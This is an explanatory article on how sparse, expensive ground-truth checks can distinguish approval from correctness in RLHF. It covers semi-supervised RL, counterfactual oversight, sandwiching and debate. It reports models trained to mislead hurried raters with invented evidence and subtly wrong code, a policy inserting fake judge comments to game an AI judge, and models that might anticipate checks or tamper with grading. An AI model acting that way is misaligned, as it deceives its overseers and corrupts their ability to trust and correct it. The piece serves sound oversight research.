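# Using rare, expensive ground-truth checks to separate approval from correctness in AI training

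## Why approval and correctness look the same during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce more outputs like the ones people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a second model to predict them, and finally optimize the first model against the second model's scores. Lambert calls those scores "at best a proxy objective". People sometimes approve of wrong outputs, and if approval is the only training signal, it can't distinguish those outputs from correct ones that people also approve of. One proposed remedy is to verify a small share of the outputs with an expensive but trustworthy method and train on the results.

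### One question, one answer, one reward

Suppose a company trains a model to answer technical questions, such as why a database query runs slowly or how to restore a failed server. Raters read each answer for a few minutes and mark it good or bad, and training rewards their *approval*. *Correctness* depends on whether the answer is right, for example whether following it restores the server, regardless of what the raters thought.

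The model under training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability π(y | x). By a convention that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states explicitly, one question with its answer makes one *episode*. The episode earns a number, the *reward*; here approval is worth 1 and disapproval 0. Rating every answer by hand would cost too much, so developers usually train a *reward model* on a sample of human judgements and let it supply the number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward J, and the direction of the adjustment is the *policy gradient*:

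∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The training algorithm samples an answer, finds the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more probable, and steps in that direction in proportion to the reward. Practical algorithms also subtract a baseline from the reward and penalize drift from the starting model, but neither step adds any information about correctness.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far approval and correctness diverge under this procedure, in a set-up close to the example. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and hired people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised the share of outputs the judges approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The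 share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so careless judging does not explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and they could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. The models are old and had about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on size.

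### Equal rewards give equal gradients

The developers' goal enters the formula above only through the number R(x, y). Suppose that every answer the policy produces in training would get the same number whether the goal was "give correct answers" or "give answers that raters approve". Then every term of the average is the same under both goals, and so is every update. Longer training doesn't separate the goals, because it only adds more identical terms.

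In that case, approval is a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. Its agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from language models and described the general cause, which is that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well in training but behave differently afterwards. Chance and what the network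 learns most easily determine which one training finds.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a language model learned to choose answers by position because option A was correct for every training question.

The company's situation is worse than the coin game in one respect, because the raters sometimes reward a wrong answer, whereas the coin game always rewarded the right thing. When approval and correctness agree, training favours neither, but when a rater approves an error, training makes that error more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two failures as goal misgeneralisation (a wrong lesson from the training data) and goal misspecification (a flawed target).

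Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about models trained on human judgments. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model ends up predicting the engineer's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess about the code. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code later, the model may still end up predicting the verdict, since predicting the verdict and reporting its best guess are both optimal on the training data. The second theorem assumes that the training procedure doesn't favor any model over another that is equally capable. Real procedures do, so the theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

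### Why more varied prompts do not help

Asking about more things and hiring more raters corrects only for random mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that independent errors scattered around a stable judgement average out as labels accumulate, while errors that lean in one direction remain and enter the reward model. The paper focuses on raters under stress, but the statistical point holds for any shared habit of judgement. Its claim about stress is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data yet.

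If raters never run the commands they read, they will approve an answer that recommends a plausible but nonexistent configuration option, whether the question is about databases, networks or backups. Training on more topics will then reward the same fault again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this preference for fluent wrong answers "confidence bias". It lists fact-checking, expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved documents as remedies, but does not list adding more prompts.

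Langosco and colleagues saw the same thing in their game. Obstacles and layouts varied a great deal across the generated levels, but the agent still learned to run to the end rather than to the coin. Results improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The variety therefore has to include situations where the two goals require different behavior. For the company, these are episodes in which someone finds out that an approved answer is wrong.

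### Checks and separating episodes

A *check* is a costly verification of one output whose result the developers treat as ground truth. A second hurried look does not qualify, because developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their raters, as Wen and colleagues point out. A *separating episode* is a checked output on which approval and correctness disagree. The most important kind here is the *accepted error*, an answer that is approved but wrong, though a correct answer that raters rejected also counts. When a check confirms the rater's judgment, the company learns something about the error rate, but the gradient does not change.

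There are three kinds of checks. In *expert review*, a senior engineer studies the answer without a time limit. With a *delayed outcome*, the company waits for evidence that will arrive anyway, such as whether the customer reopens the ticket within a month. For a *real-world result*, someone carries out the answer by running the commands on a spare server and seeing whether it starts. Expert review requires hours of a specialist's time, a delayed outcome requires waiting, and a real-world result requires staff and equipment.

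Such checks are rare because they take money and time. In the interviews behind *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), practitioners regarded expert annotators as the gold standard, but seven reported that constraints such as money and time kept them from using experts regularly. Experts can also be wrong, especially when an answer is beyond their ability to verify, but the arithmetic below assumes that a check is always right.

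### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, raters approve 9,000, and 2% of the approved answers are wrong. The raters have then approved 180 wrong answers, and the approval records cannot show which ones they are. A 2026 study of random checks formally proves this limit.

The company now checks a random 1% of all answers, which comes to a hundred checks. Each of the 180 accepted errors has a 1% chance of being checked, so the company finds 1.8 of them on average. The probability that it finds none is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%.

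If a share q of the approved answers is wrong, the probability that n random checks of approved answers all come back clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.02, it takes 149 checks to bring this probability down to 5%, close to the 150 given by the approximation 3/q. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety researchers use the same relation in reverse. When none of n patients shows a side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Ninety clean checks of approved answers are therefore compatible with an error share of up to 3.3%, or about 300 errors among the 9,000 approved answers.

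The table shows what this costs, assuming $200 per check for an hour or two of a specialist's time. The answers to check are chosen at random from a large pool of approved answers.

| Share of approved answers that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Cost at $200 a check | Average cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $5,800 | $2,000 |
| 2% | 149 | $29,800 | $10,000 |
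| 0.2% | 1,497 | $299,400 | $100,000 |

Finding an error takes more random checks as the model improves, and halving the error rate doubles the expected number. When errors are common, a few checks are enough. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the judges' verdict was wrong on 45.7% of programs after RLHF. At that rate, five random checks would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one wrong verdict. The scarcity of checks becomes the main obstacle when raters are right nearly all the time and the remaining errors still matter.

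### Three uses of a check

The least demanding use of checks is to measure the gap between approval and correctness without changing the policy. A company can detect a 2% gap with about 150 checks, although a precise estimate takes more.

The company can also *change the reward* by overriding the rater wherever a check has found an error, so that the answer gets 0 instead of 1. Christiano's 2016 proposal to reward an agent on a small share of episodes is based on this arrangement, though there the agent gets no reward signal on the other episodes. With a check rate ρ of 1%, a convincing wrong answer still gets 0.99 on average, compared with 1 for an approved correct answer, so the incentive to be correct is 0.01.

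Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why such a small difference may have no effect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy goal and the true goal diverge in a share α of training situations. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so the proxy-following policy is an acceptable result whenever α is no larger than ε.

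They then tested this on a simulated mouse in a maze, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third task, with cheese on a dish. Training methods that found and replayed the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score worked even when exceptions to the usual pattern were rarer. In the corner maze, all of these methods succeeded when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of the levels.

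The company's random 1% check finds 1.8 accepted errors per 10,000 episodes, or 0.018%. A threshold from grid mazes shouldn't be applied to language models without a test, but the threshold for even the most favourable of the three tasks is more than fifty times higher than that rate. The maze setup was also more favourable because the true reward applied in every level where the goals diverged, whereas in the company's data the other 178 accepted errors still earn full reward.

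Wen and colleagues trained models on the true correctness of every answer, which they could do because their tasks came with answer keys. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that correcting the reward works when every answer is checked, but it doesn't show how far the check rate can fall.

The third option is to *retrain the reward model* on the checked answers, so that one finding changes the scores of many unchecked answers with the same fault. Developers already update reward models in rounds; *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model with fresh human feedback on the updated policy's outputs. Checks could supply better labels at that point. This option could achieve the most per dollar, but it depends on the reward model learning to detect the fault itself and not some accidental feature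 of the few answers in which a check exposed it. If the company just adds its findings to the old labels, the training data will contain about two answers with invented configuration options marked bad and 178 marked good. The reward model will then keep scoring such answers highly unless the developers give the checked labels far more weight than the raters' own.

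## Christiano's 2016 proposal to reward an agent on a small share of episodes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in a 2016 post called "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning" that an agent see its true reward on a small share of episodes and no reward on the others. Its developers still judge it by its performance on all of them. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the company's arrangements so far, by contrast, an unchecked answer still earns whatever the rater gave it.

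*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-authored, developed the post into a research problem. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training episode, so the designers fall back on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible.

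### The setting and the slow baseline

Let z be 1 if an episode receives a check, which happens with probability ρ, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the true reward R only when z is 1, but the aim is still to maximize the average of R over all episodes. The simplest algorithm throws away the unlabelled episodes and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the rest:

∇J = E[ (z/ρ) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

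As long as z doesn't depend on the answer, this average equals the ordinary policy gradient with correctness as the reward. On average, therefore, training doesn't reward a wrong answer for being convincing.

The drawback is that the agent learns slowly. With ρ at 1%, it sees a reward about once every hundred episodes, so it needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes to learn the same amount. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline to beat. They want an algorithm that uses the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly as if every episode had a label.

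### What the unlabelled episodes can contribute

An unlabelled episode lacks the reward but still contains the agent's actions, the environment's response and any easily obtained signals. One approach that Amodei and colleagues list is to train a reward predictor on the labelled episodes and use it to estimate the reward on the others, giving less weight to estimates it is unsure of. The agent could also choose which episodes to have labelled, asking for those that would teach it most. Finally, it could use unlabelled episodes to learn how its environment behaves. That would help a robot, but it does little for the company's model, whose episode ends after one answer. For the company, the useful part of an unlabelled episode is the rater's verdict, treated as evidence about correctness.

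The agent then has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when. The cleaning robot might find that asking "is the room clean?" gives nearly the same result as a detailed evaluation, and later that looking for visible dirt takes even less effort. Amodei and colleagues think this could also make the agent more transparent. Hiding a mess under a rug would please the user but break the connection between the user's reaction and the true reward, so an agent that relies on that connection would avoid it.

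This argument needs a predictor that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that raters approve, or enough checks that uncover hidden faults. Suppose the company's predictor uses only the rater's approval as input, and 98% of approved answers are correct. It will then assign 0.98 to every unchecked approved answer. At a check rate of 1%, an approved correct answer earns 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9802 on average, and an approved wrong one earns 0.9702. The incentive to be correct is again 0.01, the same as when the company overrode its raters. Filling in the missing rewards speeds up learning about faults the predictor can detect, but for other faults it restores most of the reward for mere approval. Later estimators use the few ground-truth labels to correct this bias.

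### A ladder of label costs

In "Semi-supervised learning from side information", also from 2016, Christiano extended the idea from two signals to a series of labels, each harder to obtain than the last and available for fewer examples. The robot's check for visible dirt, the user's quick answer and the detailed evaluation would be three labels in such a series.

Suppose each rung costs the company ten times as much per answer as the rung below and covers a tenth as many answers. These prices are invented, apart from the $200 assumed earlier for the top rung.

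| Label | Cost per answer | Answers labelled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | $0.20 | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| Rater's quick reading | $2 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Rater's slow reading with the manual | $20 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Senior engineer's review | $200 | 10 | $2,000 |

The whole ladder costs $8,000, whereas having the senior engineer review all 10,000 answers would cost $2 million. The company can add a rung with labels ten times as expensive for another $2,000, provided that each rung has enough labels for the model to learn how reliable the rung below is.

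That condition is hard to meet at the top of the ladder. In the earlier example, 1.8% of all answers were accepted errors. If the ten answers that reach the engineer are a random sample, there is an 83% chance that none of them is an accepted error. The ladder works best when mistakes on one rung are common enough to appear in the small sample on the next.

### Making an expensive overseer affordable

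Christiano explained why the cost of feedback matters so much in *Efficient feedback*, a post preserved on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. His example is a question-answering system. Developers could collect human-written answers and reuse them to train every new model, which is cheap. But this method gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one, and it forces the model to answer as a person would, even when it has a clearer way. Scoring the model's own answers avoids both problems. However, the scores apply only to that model's answers, which change during training, so the developers have to keep paying for new scores.

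Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and training the question-answering system against it at the same time. He also suggested that people might compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, since the same comparison can still be used as the system improves and standards rise. He wanted this because methods with more human involvement seemed to him easier to control, but their cost put them at a disadvantage.

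The size of that disadvantage follows from two numbers. Let producing one output cost 1 unit and checking it cost k units. Then N outputs with a check rate ρ cost

N + ρN · k = N(1 + ρk)

If a company checks a fraction ρ of its outputs and each check costs k times as much as an output, the checks multiply the total cost by 1 + ρk. When a check costs ten times as much as an output, checking a tenth of the outputs doubles the total, and checking all of them multiplies it by 11. The total no more than doubles as long as ρ is at most 1/k, so an algorithm that can learn from a tenth as many labels lets its developers spend ten times as much on each label.

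The formula counts outputs, but an algorithm with sparse rewards may need more of them. If it needs s times as many episodes as it would with full labels, the relative cost is s(1 + ρk). For the baseline that ignores unlabelled episodes, s is about 1/ρ. With k at 10 and ρ at 0.1, this baseline costs 20, compared with 11 for checking everything. At those values, semi-supervised learning is cheaper than checking everything only if s is below 5.5, so the savings depend on how much the algorithm learns from unlabelled episodes.

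Checks also add much more to the cost when the overseer is a human expert. If an answer costs two cents to generate and a specialist's check costs $200, k is 10,000. Checking 1% of answers then multiplies the cost by 101, and doubling the original cost pays for one check per 10,000 answers.

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagines a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback and consults a person only on heads, perhaps 0.001% of the time. Each time, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day, and could spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. With checks on 0.001% of outputs, a check that cost 100,000 times as much as an output would only double the total cost.

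Christiano argued against lowering the rate to zero because the overseer needs some practice and the predictor needs some data. A strong predictor might need very little data, because it can draw on what else it knows about people. For example, someone who has heard a colleague say "be careful with those boxes" can guess that the colleague would object to dropping them. Christiano conceded that a good enough predictor might not be available for a given system, but he expected good enough ones by the time AI reached broadly human level. In his summary for a $50,000 grant, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, he argued that human control of each decision would become more limiting and more expensive as AI became more capable.

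### Why the agent must not foresee the check

Suppose the company checks only the answers it sends before noon, and the model has access to the time. A model that answers correctly in the morning would pass every check, even if its afternoon answers were only persuasive. More morning checks would not change its behaviour in the afternoon.

Christiano's solution, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is to choose at random which outputs to label, after the system has produced them. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't know which outputs will be checked, so it can't behave differently on them. Good behaviour on the checked outputs then implies good behaviour on the unchecked ones. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee. He thought it was stricter than most applications need, and would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure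 random number generator to pick their training examples.

The guarantee is about typical behaviour, so it protects less against rare faults. If a fault occurs in one answer in 10,000 and the company checks 1% of answers, a check will expose the fault about once in a million answers. Until then, the model's record looks clean. If the fault is a command that erases a customer's data, a later label can correct the model but can't restore the data.

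Random selection also doesn't determine the model's goal. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai restated Christiano's scheme for systems that only make predictions and listed problems it doesn't solve. For example, the model may perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions, or an approximate prediction of human behaviour may be unsafe in ways an exact one would not be.

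In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical computer does the grading and that a model could try to tamper with it. Wei Dai came to agree that this was a problem. A model whose goal is to match the true label and a model whose goal is to make the grading computer record a match behave identically in every training episode where no tampering occurs. Christiano replied that the training algorithm would not push the model towards tampering, and that the worry belonged to the separate problem of what goal a trained model ends up with. He seems right about where the worry belongs, but that doesn't make it smaller, since even random and completely accurate checks can't distinguish between two goals that always earn the same reward.

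### Could it compete with ordinary reinforcement learning?

In a later online discussion about AI-assisted overseers, a skeptic asked Christiano why such an expensive overseer wouldn't put his approach at a disadvantage when other developers would be using inexpensive reward functions. Christiano answered that the expense was acceptable only if evaluations were rare enough. An overseer ten times as expensive as the policy would have to evaluate it less than a tenth of the time, which semi-supervised reinforcement learning was meant to make possible. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

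The doubter then asked whether Christiano had any intuition that the semi-supervised version would be competitive, and gave a reason to think it wouldn't. An agent with a simple reward function can learn an accurate internal model of it and search through many possible actions for one that scores well. An agent with a complicated overseer has to use much of its capacity for a rough model of the overseer. It needs more computation to evaluate each action, so it can consider fewer. The formula ρk doesn't include this extra computation, because it covers only what the developers pay for checks.

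Another commenter worried that a few evaluations would not contain enough information to identify the true reward. This is a serious concern when checks return only a verdict. If 2% of approved answers are wrong, a right-or-wrong check on one of them yields on average about 0.14 bits, so a hundred checks yield about 14. At best, that is enough to pick one explanation out of about 16,000 equally likely ones. It may be enough to correct a reward model that is already nearly right, but it is far too little to specify from scratch what a good technical answer is. An expert's written explanation of why an answer fails provides much more information than the verdict alone.

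### Early tests

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments without running them. The simplest was to train an agent to balance a pole, showing it the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and see whether it learned nearly as fast as with full rewards. In a harder one, an agent playing Atari video games would receive a few direct reports of its score and otherwise rely on the score displayed on the screen. In one variant, the agent could change the display without changing the real score. That variant comes closest to the company's problem, because the agent can make the signal it usually sees diverge from the truth. The sparse signal in all these designs is ground truth, although a game score only stands in for the costly human evaluation that motivated them.

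In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Finn, Yu and colleagues presented what they described as the first practical algorithm for the problem. In their version, only some environments have a reward. For example, a simulated cheetah-like robot learned to jump a 0.2-metre wall with a reward and then had to jump a 0.5-metre wall without one. Their method first trains a policy where the reward is available. It then treats that policy's runs as demonstrations, infers a reward function that would explain them, and uses that function to train a new policy in the unrewarded environments, updating the function during training.

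The table gives success rates across a range of conditions. The last column gives the fraction of the method's runs that had a reward.

| Task | Trained only where reward exists | Method of Finn and colleagues | True reward in all environments | Share of runs with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% | 45% |
| Two-joint arm of varying mass | 75% | 98% | 80% | 18% |
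| Two-joint arm with camera image | 69% | 92% | 100% | 16% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% | 30% |

Unrewarded experience helped in all four tasks. In two of them, the method beat training on the true reward in every environment, which Finn and colleagues attribute to the inferred reward being easier to learn from. Fitting a reward predictor to the labelled runs was simpler but less reliable. It succeeded in 29% of obstacle tests and 60% of tests with the arm of varying mass, below the policy that never used the unrewarded environments.

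The sparse signal here was the simulator's exact reward, which was ground truth but was easy to obtain and not especially rare. The environment, not random selection, determined where the reward was available. The agent also received no easily collected approval signal alongside it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a few checks can stop an agent from exploiting its raters.

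In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got the amount of feedback down to less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict the choices. If S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards that it assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

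P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

The policy then trained on the reward model's scores for everything it did, while new comparisons kept updating the reward model. The researchers asked people to compare the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, though this selection made performance worse in some tasks.

On simulated robots, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

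Christiano and colleagues also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons according to the true reward. Because these labels were both sparse and correct, the runs are the best early evidence on whether such labels are enough to train an agent well. With 1,400 labels, the simulated robots did slightly better than when trained directly on the true reward. With 3,300, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the games BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. So in 2017 sparse, correct labels could compete with the full reward on some tasks, at least when no misleading signal was used in place of the missing labels.

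The human comparisons, by contrast, provided sparse approval. Most came from contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The researchers used the true reward only to score the results and run the baselines. Their reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, but it had no protection against mistakes that most people share, because no costlier evaluation would overrule them.

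The experiment solved the problem of quantity that Christiano had described in his posts by replacing the expensive judgement with a quick human one. RLHF for language models kept this structure, which doesn't require anyone to check whether the preferred outputs are correct.

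## Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise and experts check the result

In the 2017 experiments, a simulator could compute the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well training on human preferences had worked. Nobody has such a simulator for medical advice or legal summaries. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, suggested having experts check the results instead, an approach Cotra called *sandwiching*. Non-experts would supervise a model that is better at the task than they are, and experts who are better than the model would judge the result.

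Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. It had learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about illness, so it could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it had been trained to continue text the way a random internet user might, and it didn't reliably apply its medical knowledge. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had.

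### The three parties

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles. The non-expert knows what they want but can't do the task or oversee the model without help. The model can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. The expert can reliably evaluate the output. In the paper's set-up, the non-expert is a user who asks a model to write a requirements document for a product and may know little about software development. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies an earlier form of the idea in 2019 work by Irving and Askell.

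In Cotra's version, experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which shows what the model can do under good supervision. Non-experts then try to reach the same standard without the experts. People who can't code might supervise a model that writes short programs, or people who speak only one language well might supervise a model that translates. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help. For example, another model could explain technical terms or find relevant papers, or several people could each judge a small part of the problem.

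The natural measure of success is how much of the gap between the two kinds of supervision a method closes. Let A₀ be the share of correct outputs when non-experts supervise unaided, A₁ the share when they use the method, and A* the share under expert supervision. The *performance gap recovered* is

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (A* − A₀)

Suppose the company's model answers 70% of questions correctly when raters train it and 90% when senior engineers do. If the model reaches 85% when the raters training it can ask a second model about unfamiliar commands, the second model's help has closed three quarters of the gap.

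### Why the experts stay out of training

In sandwiching, the check is the experts' verdict on a sample of the final outputs. Unlike in Christiano's proposal, the verdict normally goes into a score and never into the reward.

No data from the experts should reach the model that the non-experts are training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Cotra's proposal that he thought many readers would miss this requirement, and Cotra agreed that she should have emphasized it more. Without it the exercise is too easy, because anyone who wants expert medical advice from a model can train it on expert medical advice. That may be a sensible way to build a product, but it doesn't show what the non-experts could have achieved alone.

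If the company trains the model on its engineers' verdicts, the model may improve, though the small number of verdicts limits how much. But the engineers' later verdicts become weaker evidence, because the model can learn their systematic errors, which the same engineers will not notice. A company that wants both the improvement and strong evidence of correctness has to keep some checks out of training, preferably checks by different experts.

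Even choosing between methods by their scores on the expert checks makes those checks less independent. Suppose the company tries 20 ways of helping its raters, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and has engineers check 100 answers from each. By chance alone, the highest score will be about 78% on average. The company would need engineers to check a fresh batch of answers to find out that the top-scoring method is no better than the others.

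Cotra applied the same caution to tools for reading a model's internal workings, because she didn't want training to select for models that look good on those tools. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the risk was manageable. He expected ordinary training to be too unsophisticated to get around a careful overseer, but he didn't expect this of a model that was trying to deceive the overseer.

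Some researchers deliberately use expert judgements both to estimate a model's accuracy and to train it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from questions that span several specialities, where no single expert can name the right answer but each may be able to rule out a wrong one. It uses these partial verdicts for both purposes. Ruling out one of four equally likely options provides about 0.4 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for naming the right one.

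### A first test that trained nothing

Samuel Bowman and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of concept in 2022. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam-style questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY asks about long passages, which participants had only limited time to consult. Before choosing an answer, participants could chat with a large language model that was often wrong. The researchers checked the answers against answer keys instead of asking experts.

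On both tasks, participants who used the model did substantially better than similar participants without it, and also better than the model alone. This is encouraging because they had no special protocol for catching mistakes and could only ask the model questions and use their own judgement.

However, Bowman and colleagues didn't train the model on the participants' answers. Its mistakes therefore hadn't been selected to get past the participants, and a few follow-up questions could expose some of them. If participants' approval became the reward, training would favour mistakes that follow-up questions don't expose. The experiment shows that non-experts can use a fixed model to reach better answers than it gives alone, but it doesn't show that they can safely train one.

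### What happens when training rewards the non-experts' approval

The study by Wen and colleagues that found a widening gap between approval and correctness has the same three parties as sandwiching, although they did not present it that way. Its raters were people such as teachers, editors and computer science students, who were non-experts mainly because they had too little time. A commenter on Cotra's proposal had suggested turning capable people into non-experts in this way.

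The answer keys were prepared without time pressure. Three to five people determined the correct answer to each question about a passage, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong |
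|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, reward model from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, while the raters accepted many more of the wrong outputs. The second row is the most striking. After training, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with only two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The reward model in that row was trained on judgments made without a time limit, so more careful training labels did not protect the hurried raters from these errors.

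In the programming experiment, a simple reward was enough for the policy to learn this. Wen and colleagues noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. Training on the two tests therefore approximated training on the raters' verdicts fairly well.

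The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Wen and colleagues also tried to catch this without an answer key, using a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

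The raters' only help was a simple interface for running the programs, so the study measured A₀, the unaided baseline. It did not test whether a good method of assistance would have remained effective under the same training.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

One candidate for such a method is *debate*, in which one AI system argues against another's answer in front of a judge. Earlier studies mostly measured whether debates helped a judge, without training the debaters, and got mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used an AI judge in place of human raters, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

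The policy was a mid-sized Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with reference answers. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was r, the share of favourable votes. In debate, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

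In both arrangements, Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers only to score the results, not to set the reward, so the answers served as the expert check in sandwiching. In a separate run, they used the reference answers to set the reward, which let them estimate A*, the performance that full ground truth makes possible.

To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between verdicts and truth. With TP for correct answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for accepted errors and FN for correct answers rejected, it is

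MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. Suppose training then makes the policy's answers more persuasive without making it any better at mathematics, and the judge now accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.92, while the MCC falls to 0.29.

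Real training went much the same way in the baseline. The reward kept rising while the MCC and, eventually, the accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and it did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

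| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

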